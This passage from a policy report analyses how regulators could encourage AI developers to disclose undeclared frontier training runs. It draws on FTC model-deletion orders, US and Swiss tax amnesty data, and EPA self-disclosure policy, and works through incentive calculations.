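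A hold on deployment addresses the danger more directly, since the public doesn't use an unassessed model while the work is going on. New York already imposes such a hold for a missing registration, because a large developer can't deploy a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes a wider power, under which the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. A hold doesn't prevent theft of the model, so security work can't wait for the assessment. The cost of a hold to the developer depends on how fast officials read the results. If the hold lasted 20 weeks instead of ten, the developer would need to put its chance of discovery at 50 per cent for disclosure to be worthwhile.

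Deletion has a precedent in American consumer protection, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. The first such order, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, was against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019. In the better-known case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo app company, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a settlement that became final in 2021, the company agreed to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the improper data and allowed 90 days for deletion, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The company, renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied, but outsiders would find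 it hard to prove that no copy survived.

The settlement was a change of policy, since the agency had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on the disputed data in an earlier children's privacy case (Weil, 2021). Rebecca Slaughter, then the agency's acting chair, compared deletion with the routine recovery of ill-gotten gains. Everalbum lost its models but paid no fine, according to LexBlog, so the agency took only what it regarded as the proceeds. A disclosure scheme normally also drops the punishment and keeps the recovery.

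The comparison with undeclared AI runs is weak in one important way, because Everalbum's alleged wrong lay in the data it used to build its models. If a developer trained a model on lawful data with lawful chips and failed to notify anyone, nothing that went into the model was illegal. Deletion would be easier to defend if the chips were smuggled, but the developer would then have even less reason to come forward.

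LexBlog also points out that large companies can often rebuild a deleted model in days or weeks. For frontier models, the time depends on the hardware. Even the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier would need at least 12 days to repeat a run of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would at least get a second run that the developer had declared and secured from the start. Deletion is the only remedy here that puts the developer back at the point where the duty arose, but it wastes the first run and destroys a model that officials might have wanted to examine.

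The FTC has meanwhile moved away from such orders. Law360, a legal news service, reports that the FTC's 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group requires neither deletion nor payment. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, saying the case unduly burdened AI innovation. The Trump administration had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders for such burdens, according to Hogan Lovells. American developers currently have little reason to fear losing a model over a reporting failure.

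Threatening to delete the models of developers that stay silent could help a disclosure scheme more than requiring deletion from those that report. Suppose a developer that reports only has to do the €20 million of work, while one that the regulator catches pays the fine and loses its €200 million model. Reporting then makes sense once the chance of being caught reaches about 8 per cent. The threat works only if developers believe that a regulator would destroy a valuable model that customers rely on, and if courts would accept this as proportionate to a missing notification. The strongest measure listed in Article 93 is taking the model off the market.

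### The extra time for older models

The European transition period postpones the duty itself, giving providers of models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the period sensible because preparing to comply takes a lot of time and effort. Later amendments to the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, which sets the deadline, changed other dates but not this one.

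The Commission's guidelines relax the duty further where providers can't correct past omissions. Providers of these older models don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where this isn't possible, as the law firm BCLP explains, and the guidelines recognise that some information about training data may no longer exist. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that a provider must still disclose and justify any missing information.

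A developer that hid a training run and one whose model predates the rules may both lack the records the law now requires. But only the first has broken a duty, so a regulator could treat its missing records as it treats those for older models, without also giving it the two years that developers of older models get to comply. With those two years, developers that hid runs would have longer to comply than rivals that released models at the same time and met their duties at once.

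Extra time is a weak incentive. If the invented developer could put off half its work for a year, at 10 per cent interest, its total cost in today's money would fall only from €20 million to €19.1 million, and the detection probability needed from 25 to 24 per cent. The extra time may matter more to a start-up that can't find €20 million at once.

### Forgiving work that protects other people

Forgiving half the safety work encourages reporting much more than delaying the work does. Reporting becomes worthwhile once a developer thinks it has a 12.5 per cent chance of being caught, but half the safety work is never done.

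The case for making this trade is that a developer that puts p at 15 per cent won't report if the regulator waives only the fine, so the trade gets the regulator half the work instead of none. The regulator would also learn that the model exists, which lets it ask questions and act quickly if something goes wrong.

The regulator can't offer the discount only to developers who need it. Suppose there are ten hidden developers like the one in the example. Four put p at 25 per cent or more, three put it between 12.5 and 25, and three put it lower. If the regulator waives the fine but insists on all the work, four report and do €80 million of work in total. If it also forgives half the work, seven report but do only €70 million, so the regulator knows about more models but gets less protection. Because each developer does half as much, twice as many would have to report to keep the total the same.

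That result changes if the first half of the spending achieves most of the risk reduction. Suppose it achieves 80 per cent. Seven developers doing half the work then remove as much risk as 5.6 developers doing all of it, compared with four under the stricter offer. So the best argument for forgiving principal depends on whether a regulator can tell which half matters more. That is plausible for documentation but much less so for evaluations, because a developer often doesn't know which test will find the dangerous ability until it has run them.

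One objection to the trade can't be settled by calculation. When a government forgives tax, it gives up money owed to the public, and taxpayers can vote that government out. When it waives security measures for a dangerous model, the people who bear the risk may live in other countries and may never learn that an official accepted it for them. A similar concern underlies the environmental agency's insistence on correction and its refusal to extend the policy to violations that seriously hurt someone. A regulator that had waived half the duty would also be in a poor position if the model later caused harm because of that waiver. If it then demanded the other half, it would be going back on its promise to developers, as Italy did with the users of its tax shield.

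If the overdue work can still reduce the danger, this objection seems stronger than the case for the trade. It doesn't apply to excusing work that can no longer be done, such as tests on a training stage that left no copy, provided the developer states the gap openly. A government that still wanted the 12.5 per cent threshold could get it by paying for half of the overdue work, for example by having a public laboratory run the evaluations. All the work would then get done, but the state would spend €10 million on a company that broke the law, and competitors that had paid their own €20 million on time would be entitled to ask for the same.

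## Who came forward in tax programmes?

In theory, a disclosure scheme attracts people who now expect to be caught, while those who still feel safe ignore it. Tax offices can check this because their records show who came forward, how much each person had hidden and what they reported in later years. Several offices have let economists study these records.

### The American offshore programmes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened programmes for owners of undeclared foreign accounts in 2003, 2009, 2011 and 2012. *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that all four followed the pattern of the UBS case, in which the IRS obtained some owners' names, often by court order, and invited others to confess before it found them. The IRS then searched the confessions for banks and advisers that had helped hide the money,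 and so identified a new group to pursue.

People who confessed in 2009 named several Swiss banks besides UBS, and the American authorities then pressed those banks for their client lists. One Swiss bank pleaded guilty to helping Americans hide income, agreed to pay about $74 million and closed. An AI developer that confesses could also name the reseller or data-centre operator that supplied it, and that company may have other customers who haven't reported.

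Participants in all four programmes owed back taxes, interest and a penalty on the unpaid tax. From 2009 the IRS added a charge on the highest balance the account had reached.

| Programme | Standard charge on the highest balance | Disclosures | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | None | 1,321 | $200 million |
| 2009 | 20% | 15,000 | $4.1 billion by the end of 2012 |
| 2011 | 25% | 18,000 | $1.4 billion by the end of 2012 |
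| 2012 | 27.5% | About 5,000 by early 2013 | Not available |

The 2003 programme had the mildest terms and attracted the fewest people. It was open for three months, compared with almost seven in 2009, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference. Evaders faced some threat of being caught in both years. The 2003 programme followed court orders for records of payment cards issued by offshore banks, and by 2009 the IRS was also about to receive names from UBS. IRS officials told GAO that publicity about the court orders did more than anything else to bring people in.

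The IRS (2018) announced that it would close the last programme in September 2018 and reported that disclosures had fallen from about 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017. By the time of the announcement, more than 56,000 taxpayers had paid a total of $11.1 billion. The decline doesn't prove that rising penalties drove people away, because many of those who feared discovery had already come forward, and from 2012 some could use the cheaper streamlined procedures for non-wilful cases.

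According to the IRS's *Offshore Voluntary Compliance Efforts Top $10 Billion* (2016), 55,800 taxpayers in the main programme had paid more than $9.9 billion by October 2016, an average of about $177,000. Another 48,000 had used the streamlined procedures and paid about $450 million, an average of roughly $9,400.

### Reporting without confessing

Many Americans with hidden accounts started to report them without joining a disclosure programme. Anyone in the United States whose foreign accounts together exceed $10,000 must file a yearly report on them. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used IRS records to count the US residents who filed this report for the first time or joined a disclosure programme. They found about 40,000 a year from 2005 to 2008 and about 90,000 in 2009. If 2009 would otherwise have resembled 2008, the crackdown produced about 50,000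 extra disclosures, covering accounts worth roughly $100 billion. Only about 15,000 of these people joined the programme. The other 35,000 made what tax lawyers call a "quiet disclosure", in which a person starts to comply without admitting past violations.

The pattern of new filings points to evasion, although some of the 35,000 may have owed no tax and only learned about the form from the publicity. Among filers with American addresses, the number reporting an account in a tax haven for the first time tripled, while the number reporting accounts elsewhere rose by 65 per cent. First-time reports of accounts in the Cayman Islands went from about 300 to about 4,500. Americans living abroad, who have an obvious reason to hold a foreign account, filed at much the same rate as before. The new filers also began to report more interest and dividends, mostly from sources that no American bank had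 reported, while their wages hardly changed.

Quiet disclosers escaped the charge on the balance but risked prosecution if the IRS later discovered their evasion. Most of them seem not to have amended their reports for earlier years. In 2009, about 7,000 people outside the programme amended their account reports for earlier years, compared with about 1,000 in a normal year.

The IRS's four searches found only several hundred quiet disclosures, and the most productive search was an attempt to reroute misaddressed forms. GAO found 10,595 people outside the 2009 programme who had filed late or amended versions of both their tax returns and their account reports. Only an examination could establish how many of them had made quiet disclosures. GAO's search would have missed anyone who reported an old account as if it were new, so GAO suggested auditing a random sample of first-time filers and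 checking when they had opened their accounts.

A tax office gains much from a quiet discloser because it can tax the income from then on. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the crackdown raised tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year, mostly from people outside the programme. An AI regulator would gain less from a developer that reports its new training runs correctly but never mentions an earlier one. The regulator could supervise the new models, but it still wouldn't know about the old one, which customers may be using and which someone could steal. GAO's suggestion would work well here too. When a developer files for the first time, the regulator could ask when it acquired its chips and what it did with them before.

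### Already exposed or still safe?

Switzerland is the clearest test of whether fear of discovery makes people come forward, because its government introduced the amnesty several years before the threat. Since 2010, Swiss taxpayers have been able to confess once in their lives and pay only up to ten years of back taxes, with interest. Nobody planned the amnesty around a new source of data. In 2013, the G20 countries endorsed a system in which tax offices automatically send each other details of foreigners' bank accounts. Switzerland's law on these exchanges took effect in January 2017, and the country made its first exchange in September 2018.

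Baselgia (2023), in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*, asked all 26 Swiss cantons for their amnesty figures and estimated those that were missing. From 2010 to 2020, 155,658 taxpayers disclosed at least 66.4 billion francs of hidden assets, about 10 per cent of Switzerland's annual output. Baselgia compared the growth in disclosures with that in a group unaffected by the automatic exchange of information, and attributes nearly 70 per cent of the participants, about 107,000 people, to the exchange.

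The other 49,000 or so came forward without that pressure, which is more than the simplest theory would predict. The full waiver of the fine may explain some of them. Before 2010 a Swiss evader who confessed paid a fine of 20 per cent of the back taxes, and Baselgia finds that taxpayers didn't take up that offer, as the theory predicts when detection is unlikely. But the waiver can't explain them all, because the back taxes alone should have deterred anyone who felt certain they wouldn't be caught. Some may have worried about leaks or informants, and others may have wanted to settle their affairs.

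A few moderately wealthy participants declared real estate, which the tax office wouldn't otherwise have learned about because the exchange doesn't cover it. They may have misunderstood the new system, or decided to declare everything at once. Baselgia finds no such disclosures among the richest 10 per cent. A vague threat can therefore prompt disclosures from people the authority couldn't have caught, but it seems to work less well on those who can pay for good advice, as most developers of large AI models can.

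Baselgia warns that the Swiss result may not carry over to countries where banks and employers already report people's income. Before 2017, Swiss officials had no such reports to check tax returns against, so the exchange was a very large change. An AI regulator is closer to the Swiss position because it depends mainly on what developers choose to report.

Germany had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In early 2010 the state acquired data on account holders from an employee of a bank in a tax haven, and voluntary disclosures rose sharply immediately afterwards, as Dominika Langenmayr describes in the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* The timing is hard to explain except by fear of being in the data, but it doesn't show how many of those who confessed were in it.

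About 15,000 people joined the American programme of 2009. Even if they included everyone on the UBS list of about 4,450 names, more than 10,000 others, whom UBS was not going to name, came forward in response to a risk they couldn't measure.

The risk also affected how people came forward. Johannesen and colleagues found that around 45 per cent of programme participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with less than 10 per cent of the people whom the crackdown led to file outside the programme. For the Cayman Islands, where the IRS had taken no comparable action, the shares were negligible inside the programme and about 10 per cent outside it. People whose bank was under investigation used the programme to get protection from prosecution, while many of the others risked reporting quietly outside it.

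Some participants had tried to hide their money better before they came forward. GAO read a random sample of 30 cases with offshore penalties of at least $1 million, and estimates that about 70 per cent of such taxpayers had accounts at UBS (the sample is small, so the true share could be from 51 to 85 per cent). Several had moved money from UBS to smaller Swiss banks in 2008, while the American government was trying to get the client list. An AI developer could similarly respond to a leak from one cloud provider by moving its work to another, and the regulator may then have to pursue the second provider too before the developer comes forward.

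Factors other than fear of detection also affect whether people come forward. Argentina's 2016 amnesty uncovered assets worth 21 per cent of the country's annual output, the largest share on record. Baselgia reports that Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, who studied the amnesty, credit tax incentives, a favourable political climate and heavy publicity, as well as the threat of detection. The Dutch amnesty attracted only about 27,000 people between 2002 and 2018, from a population about twice Switzerland's, and uncovered 1.6 per cent of annual output. Because several causes worked together in each country, a regulator can't tell from these totals how much any one of them would add.

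A credible threat makes disclosure much more productive than investigation. Disclosures had brought in more than $7 billion when the IRS reported that thousands of civil audits of offshore cases had produced tens of millions. Disclosures also take less work to process, because the evader knows where the money is. In a survey of German tax offices that Langenmayr describes, two-thirds of the offices that gave an estimate said a voluntary disclosure cut their working time by more than 80 per cent. The same should hold for AI, because the developer has the training logs, which an investigator might have to reconstruct from electricity bills and chip purchases.

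### Rich or modest?

The American participants were well off, but most were not among the very rich. GAO estimates that the median account held about $570,000 in the 10,439 cases from the 2009 programme that the IRS had closed by November 2012. A tenth held less than $79,000 and another tenth more than $4 million. Johannesen and colleagues report a median annual income of about $160,000 in the year before disclosure for both programme participants and other first-time filers. About 60 per cent of each group were in the top tenth of American incomes.

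By March 2012, 378 cases with offshore penalties of at least $1 million made up about 6 per cent of the closed cases but 49 per cent of the total penalty amount. If danger is as unevenly spread among undeclared AI models as penalties were among these cases, counting disclosures would be a poor way to judge a scheme, because twenty disclosures of models just above the European threshold could matter less than one of a model trained with 100 times as much compute.

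The mix of Swiss participants changed when the threat of detection reached more people. Baselgia's totals work out to an average of about 329,000 francs for each participant whom the data exchange brought in, and about 641,000 for the others. After 2017, participants were much more likely to come from lower down the wealth distribution. Johannesen and colleagues mention a theory that predicts this, in which tougher enforcement works best on the owners of the smallest accounts.

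One reason is that concealment costs money. A person with €50 million can pay for a chain of companies and trusts, while someone with €200,000 probably has an account in their own name. The international exchange requires banks to identify the real owners behind shell companies, but Baselgia doubts how well it works for the wealthiest people. In AI, even the smallest undeclared run belongs to an organisation that can spend millions of dollars on chips, so there is no close equivalent to the small account holders who responded most to tax enforcement. The nearest would be a start-up that rented computing from a well-known provider under its own name. A company that bought chips through intermediaries would be more like the person with trusts.

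### Wilful or careless?

By March 2018 about 65,000 taxpayers had used the streamlined procedures, compared with 56,000 in the main programme. Over half of the participants had therefore certified that they were careless and not dishonest, but some had a strong reason to certify this even if it was false. For the invented account in the previous chapter, the streamlined route cost less than a quarter as much as the main programme, so an evader who thought the IRS couldn't disprove a claim of ignorance would have been tempted to make one.

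The main programme also included careless people. In a quarter of the closed cases from 2009, the extra tax for all six years came to $1,661 or less, and in a tenth it came to $103 or less. Few people would deliberately keep a secret account abroad to save $103. The tax figures alone can't show whether people hid accounts on purpose, because an account may hold undeclared income from before 2003, the earliest year the IRS examined. But GAO also found case files in which immigrants said they hadn't known they had to report accounts they had opened at home before moving to the United States. IRS officials admitted that none of their education work was aimed at new immigrants.

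The large cases were mixed too. GAO estimates that 47 per cent of taxpayers with penalties of $1 million or more had inherited their accounts, and that 40 per cent held them through complex arrangements such as foreign trusts, foundations and companies. Both estimates come from the sample of 30 and could be wrong by almost 20 percentage points. Some of the companies existed only to conceal the owner, which is strong evidence of intent. Inheriting an account is weaker evidence about intent, since many heirs left millions of dollars unreported for years after receiving them.

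The 2009 programme treated nearly all of these people alike. In 96 per cent of the closed cases with an offshore penalty, the IRS charged the standard 20 per cent of the highest balance. The penalty was a burden on people with small, low-earning accounts because it did not depend on how much tax they had avoided. Suppose one person keeps $100,000 in an account that earns 1 per cent a year, spends the interest and owes 25 per cent tax on it. Over six years they avoid $1,500 in tax, and the penalty is $20,000, about 13 times as much. Another person keeps $5 million in investments that earn 5 per cent a year and owes 35 per cent tax on the earnings. Over the same period they avoid $525,000, and the penalty is $1 million, less than twice as much.

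The National Taxpayer Advocate, an IRS office that represents taxpayers' interests, found that people paid proportionally more in small, careless cases than in large ones. The IRS responded in 2011 by introducing a rate of 12.5 per cent for accounts below $75,000, and it let participants from 2009 apply for the rate retroactively. In September 2012 it opened the first version of the streamlined procedures, which charged no offshore penalty to people with simple returns who owed less than $1,500 a year.

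An AI regulator that based its disclosure charge on turnover or the size of the training run would repeat the mistake of the 2009 tax programme. A large company that had done all the safety work but forgotten the notification would pay more than a smaller one that had deliberately skipped everything. A separate track for non-wilful cases would avoid this, but the regulator would need more than the developer's word to decide who qualifies. It could check, for example, whether the company's lawyers had discussed the threshold before training began.

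The proportions of wilful and careless people in the American programmes probably don't apply to AI. Millions of people move between countries, and few of them read the rules on foreign accounts. But an organisation that can train a model with 10^26 FLOP almost certainly employs lawyers, though a firm just above the European threshold might not.

### The people who stayed hidden

Data on disclosers can't show how many evaders ignored the offer, or what they were like. Johannesen and colleagues compare the $100 billion uncovered by the American crackdown with the estimated total of about $1,000 billion that American households held offshore at the time. Some of the remaining $900 billion was legally declared, so the programmes missed less than that. But the researchers think the crackdown could have achieved more. They cite studies in which evaders responded to enforcement by moving money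 to uncooperative countries or adding layers of anonymous companies.

Baselgia shows how much findings about who came forward depend on who is in the data. He linked amnesty records to the ordinary tax returns of everyone in the canton of Bern, which has about 12 per cent of the Swiss population. He also had records of every case of evasion that Bern's officials uncovered themselves.

| Wealth in the canton of Bern | Share belonging to the richest 1% |
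|---|---|
| Hidden wealth found by officials, 2010–2020 | Less than 25% |
| Wealth reported on tax returns | 37.7% |
| Hidden wealth disclosed in the amnesty, 2010–2020 | About 46% |
| Hidden wealth disclosed in the amnesty, 2010–2016 | About 60% |

The amnesty records suggest that the rich hide more than their share, whereas the cases officials found themselves suggest that they hide less. Officials in Bern look for people whose wealth has grown faster than their income can explain, and this method can easily miss a foreign account that has never appeared on a tax return. Baselgia thinks the richest 1 per cent probably hold about 60 per cent of all hidden wealth, but he calls this a hypothesis because people chose whether to enter the amnesty. If the richest evaders were the least willing to confess, the true share would be higher.

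Leaks help because they include people who would never have volunteered. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman matched leaked client records to tax returns in Scandinavia and found that offshore wealth was highly concentrated among the richest households and almost never declared. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha used the Panama Papers, the leaked files of a Panamanian law firm, to study evasion in Colombia. But a leak covers only the clients of one bank or law firm, whose wealth and methods may not be typical. Some of those clients will have paid their taxes.

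Random audits, which Bern doesn't use, avoid this bias by giving every taxpayer a known chance of selection. But the auditor still has to find the account, which is hardest when the owner is rich and has hired skilled help. Baselgia cites a formal model by Guyton and colleagues in which the richest evaders pay for special forms of concealment that ordinary enforcement doesn't detect. Random audits can therefore make evasion look more concentrated in the middle class than it is.

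For AI, even drawing a sample for random audits would be difficult. A tax office can use a register of taxpayers, but no regulator has a register of everyone who could have trained a large model. It could sample from a list of large data centres or chip buyers, but would miss anyone who had kept off that list. Leaked sales records from a chip reseller would resemble the leaked bank data more closely. A regulator could use them to estimate what share of the reseller's large customers had reported their training runs, but would learn little about other resellers' customers.

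### Did disclosers stay compliant?

The Swiss evidence on whether participants keep reporting their wealth is encouraging. Baselgia followed amnesty participants in Bern and compared them with taxpayers who had looked similar beforehand. Participants' reported wealth rose by more than 50 per cent on average when they joined and stayed at that level in the following years. Richer participants disclosed less relative to what they had already reported, but the increase lasted for every type of evader he examined.

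Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman studied about 1,500 Norwegians who came forward between 2008 and 2016, and found little sign that they then turned to legal ways of reducing their tax. Baselgia interprets his own results the same way.

In the United States, programme participants reported about 112 per cent more capital income in the year after disclosure than they would have if their reported income had followed the trend of people who had always reported their foreign accounts. Other first-time filers reported about 63 per cent more. Roughly half of them would have filed that year anyway, so those who filed because of the crackdown must have increased their reported income by considerably more than 63 per cent. Johannesen and colleagues conclude that the effect on this group was at least similar to the effect on programme participants.

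Lasting compliance doesn't prove that a person disclosed everything. Someone with two hidden accounts could declare one, report it faithfully for years and keep the other hidden, and their tax record would look the same as an honest discloser's. An AI developer with two undeclared training runs could likewise declare only one.

The disclosers also had less opportunity to hide money again. By the time Baselgia's data end, foreign banks were sending details of Swiss residents' accounts to the tax office every year, and a Swiss taxpayer who confesses a second time pays the 20 per cent fine. The reporting system, rather than the amnesty, may therefore explain some of the good behaviour he observed. After a developer confesses, the regulator knows which company to question about its next model, but no cloud provider or chip seller currently sends European or American regulators a yearly statement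 of what the developer trained.

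## What have companies disclosed to environmental, chemical and aviation regulators?

A factory that doesn't tell the authorities about a dangerous chemical is in a similar position to an AI developer that doesn't report a training run. Both must inform a regulator and take precautions, and both know more about the danger than the regulator does. American environmental and aviation authorities have long treated companies more leniently if they report such failures themselves. Research on the Environmental Protection Agency's version, its audit policy, shows what companies disclose and how they behave afterwards.

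### The conditions of the audit policy

Companies can often find their own violations more cheaply than inspectors can. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants. But companies had reason not to look, because several that reported unlawful emissions, including the brewer Coors, received large fines for violations that officials might never have detected. Some states responded by keeping companies' internal audits out of court, and the EPA issued its own audit policy in 1995.

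*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists nine conditions that a company must meet to avoid the entire punitive part of the fine.

| Condition | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance programme |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or settlement required the check that found it |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA within 21 days of discovery |
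| Independent disclosure | It did so before officials announced an inspection or anyone gave notice of a lawsuit |
| Correction | It corrected the violation and repaired any harm within 60 days, unless technical problems prevented this |
| Prevention | It identified the cause and took steps to stop a recurrence |
| No repeat | The site had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the parent company's other sites had none in the past five |
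| No exclusion | The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger and broke no order or settlement |
| Cooperation | It gave the EPA the documents it asked for |

The EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the conditions (EPA, 2021). Critics objected that the policy is only guidance to officials, so companies can't enforce the discount. Companies originally had 10 days to disclose. FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* reports that 53 of the first 274 disclosures missed that deadline, although about half of those met every other condition. The EPA extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000.

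Conditions like these would suit an AI developer that had just discovered its mistake. A developer that had known about an undeclared run for a year would fail the prompt disclosure test, even if it was willing to confess. The requirement that discovery be voluntary would cause problems in Illinois, where the new law requires independent compliance audits, because violations found in a compulsory audit wouldn't qualify. A developer with several undeclared runs could also fail the rule against repeat violations unless the regulator treated them as one disclosure.

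The audit policy's record is therefore mainly evidence about companies that were careless or had only recently found a problem, and much weaker evidence about companies that hide violations on purpose.

### Mostly paperwork

By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 sites, and the EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico classified about 3,400 of the disclosed violations by type, from 137 cases between 1994 and 1999, and compared them with violations the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations but only 17 per cent of those the EPA had found.

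The disclosed violations also seem to have been less serious. Pfaff and Sanchirico measured severity by the fine the EPA proposed before any discount. The proposed fine averaged $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in the agency's ordinary administrative cases. In cases that went to court, the average was about $527,000.

The comparison is descriptive. Inspectors look for the violations that worry them most, so reporting failures may make up more than 17 per cent of all violations. But companies rarely disclosed the kinds of violation that make up most of the agency's ordinary cases.

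Pfaff and Sanchirico offer an explanation based on the fact that the EPA waives only the gravity part of a fine. Let x be the share of the full fine, F, that reflects gravity, and p the detection probability. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), while one that stays silent expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when

x > 1 − p

In one case the telephone company GTE disclosed that it hadn't told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. It paid the $52,264 it had saved by not reporting them, and the EPA waived the other $2.38 million, or 98 per cent of the fine. Reporting was therefore worthwhile if GTE thought its chance of being caught was just over 2 per cent. A company that had avoided buying expensive pollution equipment might have saved an amount equal to half its fine, and would report only if it put the chance above 50 per cent. Pfaff and Sanchirico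 know how the fine was split in only eight of the disclosed cases. In six of them, the gravity component, which is the part the EPA can waive, made up about 98 per cent or more of the fine. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

The same reasoning probably applies to AI. A developer that did all the safety work but forgot to file the notification has saved almost nothing, so waiving the penalty cancels nearly everything it owes, while a developer that skipped the safety work still has to pay for it. A scheme modelled on the audit policy would therefore tend to attract late notifications from developers that had otherwise behaved well.

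Such notifications might be more useful to an AI regulator than news of GTE's batteries was to the EPA. An undeclared run is a reporting failure, and it may involve a powerful model unknown outside the company. Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly acknowledge that a missing report about a large store of dangerous chemicals can matter more than a slow leak of a mild one.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest other reasons for the pattern. Missing forms may be cheaper to find than leaks. Private citizens can more easily sue over past emissions than over a corrected filing, so a company may fix a serious violation and tell nobody. Some companies may also disclose minor violations to distract officials from major ones, but Pfaff and Sanchirico have no direct evidence of this.

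The EPA now handles some of these disclosures automatically. According to the National Law Review, the agency's website closes chemical-reporting cases without a penalty if they meet all nine conditions, and officials check a sample of the cases. An AI regulator would probably receive few enough disclosures to read every one.

### Who discloses, and what happens next?

Few companies use the policy in any year. Stafford reports that 1,158 sites disclosed a violation in 2001, out of about 1.1 million that the EPA regulated. Among sites that handle hazardous waste, about 0.05 per cent disclosed one. Officials found violations at 1 per cent of all such sites, even though they inspected only 3 per cent.

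Recent contact with officials seems to make disclosure more likely. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) links disclosure to earlier inspections and enforcement actions, and Stafford finds that hazardous-waste sites were less likely to disclose if nobody had inspected them for five years. However, *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement encourage disclosure. It compares 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that officials caught in the same period.

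The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Officials had caught every company in the second group, so probably many of those companies had been inspected too. All three findings are correlations. Frequently inspected sites may be larger or more complicated and so have more violations to disclose, and statistical adjustments can remove only some of that difference.

The most credible comparison concerns what companies did after disclosing. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compares changes at 688 sites that had disclosed violations with changes at sites that had not. All were subject to the main American law on air pollution. Toffel and Short matched sites in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years.

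After disclosing, sites had 20 per cent fewer one-off releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and ruptured tanks, than the comparison group's experience would predict. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7 before disclosure. The improvement came from sites with clean recent records, where releases fell by 23 per cent. Toffel and Short found no clear improvement at sites with recent violations.

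The two groups had followed similar trends before the disclosures, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so if no site had disclosed. But the companies chose whether to disclose, so something else may have caused the improvement. For example, a site that hires a better manager may both disclose violations and have fewer spills. The sites also reported the releases themselves, although a company that had begun to check its equipment more carefully should notice more releases. Toffel and Short's published version (2011) also concludes that disclosers improved.

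The difference between companies with clean and poor records is the most useful part of the result for an AI regulator. If the same pattern holds for AI, a voluntary disclosure is a reason to expect careful behaviour only if the developer has a good compliance record. But most AI developers will have hardly any record when the first scheme opens, because the duties are so new.

Officials also inspected sites less often after they had disclosed. Toffel and Short estimate that inspections fell by 17 per cent on average and by 23 per cent for sites with clean records, with no clear change for the others. Stafford, who studied hazardous waste, finds a much larger fall of about four-fifths in the following year. Sites with poor records benefited most, and for a typical site of that kind the chance of an inspection dropped from 15.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

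Some states give disclosers legal immunity, and Stafford's estimate depends on the stronger assumption that these laws affect inspections only by encouraging disclosure. That assumption is open to doubt because, although she finds no direct link between immunity and inspections, she finds fewer inspections in states with other laws that encourage self-policing. The matched comparison is more reliable, but it covers a different environmental law.

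If Stafford is right, a company could disclose a trivial violation and gain a year in which nobody looks for serious ones. She thinks this does little harm at current levels of participation, since almost 90 per cent of the hazardous-waste sites had gone five years without an inspection. An AI regulator with only a few dozen developers to watch could do far more harm by relaxing its scrutiny of one that was hiding a serious violation. The EPA officially promises disclosers no relief from inspections, and an AI regulator would have even more reason to do the same.

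Generous terms can also weaken the incentive to avoid violations. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across American states from 1989 to 2003. They found that toxic pollution tended to fall where states protected audit documents or granted limited immunity, but rose where immunity was sweeping. States don't adopt these laws at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

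### The chemical studies companies had kept back

A company that had withheld information for years couldn't meet the audit policy's deadline, but the EPA's 1991 Compliance Audit Program was open to chemical companies in that position. Participants agreed to search their files and hand over studies they should already have submitted under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. That section requires chemical companies to tell the agency immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty covers unpublished findings, such as a worrying result from an animal experiment.

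In return, the EPA agreed in advance to charge each company a set penalty for each late study, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 per day for each violation, which could have added up to far more for a study that had gone unreported for ten years. More than 100 companies joined and submitted over 10,000 studies.

Once a company's fines reached the $1 million cap, disclosing more studies did not increase them, so the company had no reason to withhold any to save on fines. A cap could likewise remove this reason for an AI developer to conceal some of its undeclared runs. The disadvantage is that the companies with the most violations pay the least per violation.

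The programme was less successful with information about environmental contamination. Companies complained that the EPA's guidance didn't make clear which incidents they had to report. The agency suspended the disputed guidance, put off that part of the programme, and didn't finalise new guidance until 2003. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it opened an amnesty before deciding how to count synthetic data and merged models, because developers wouldn't know whether they had anything to declare.

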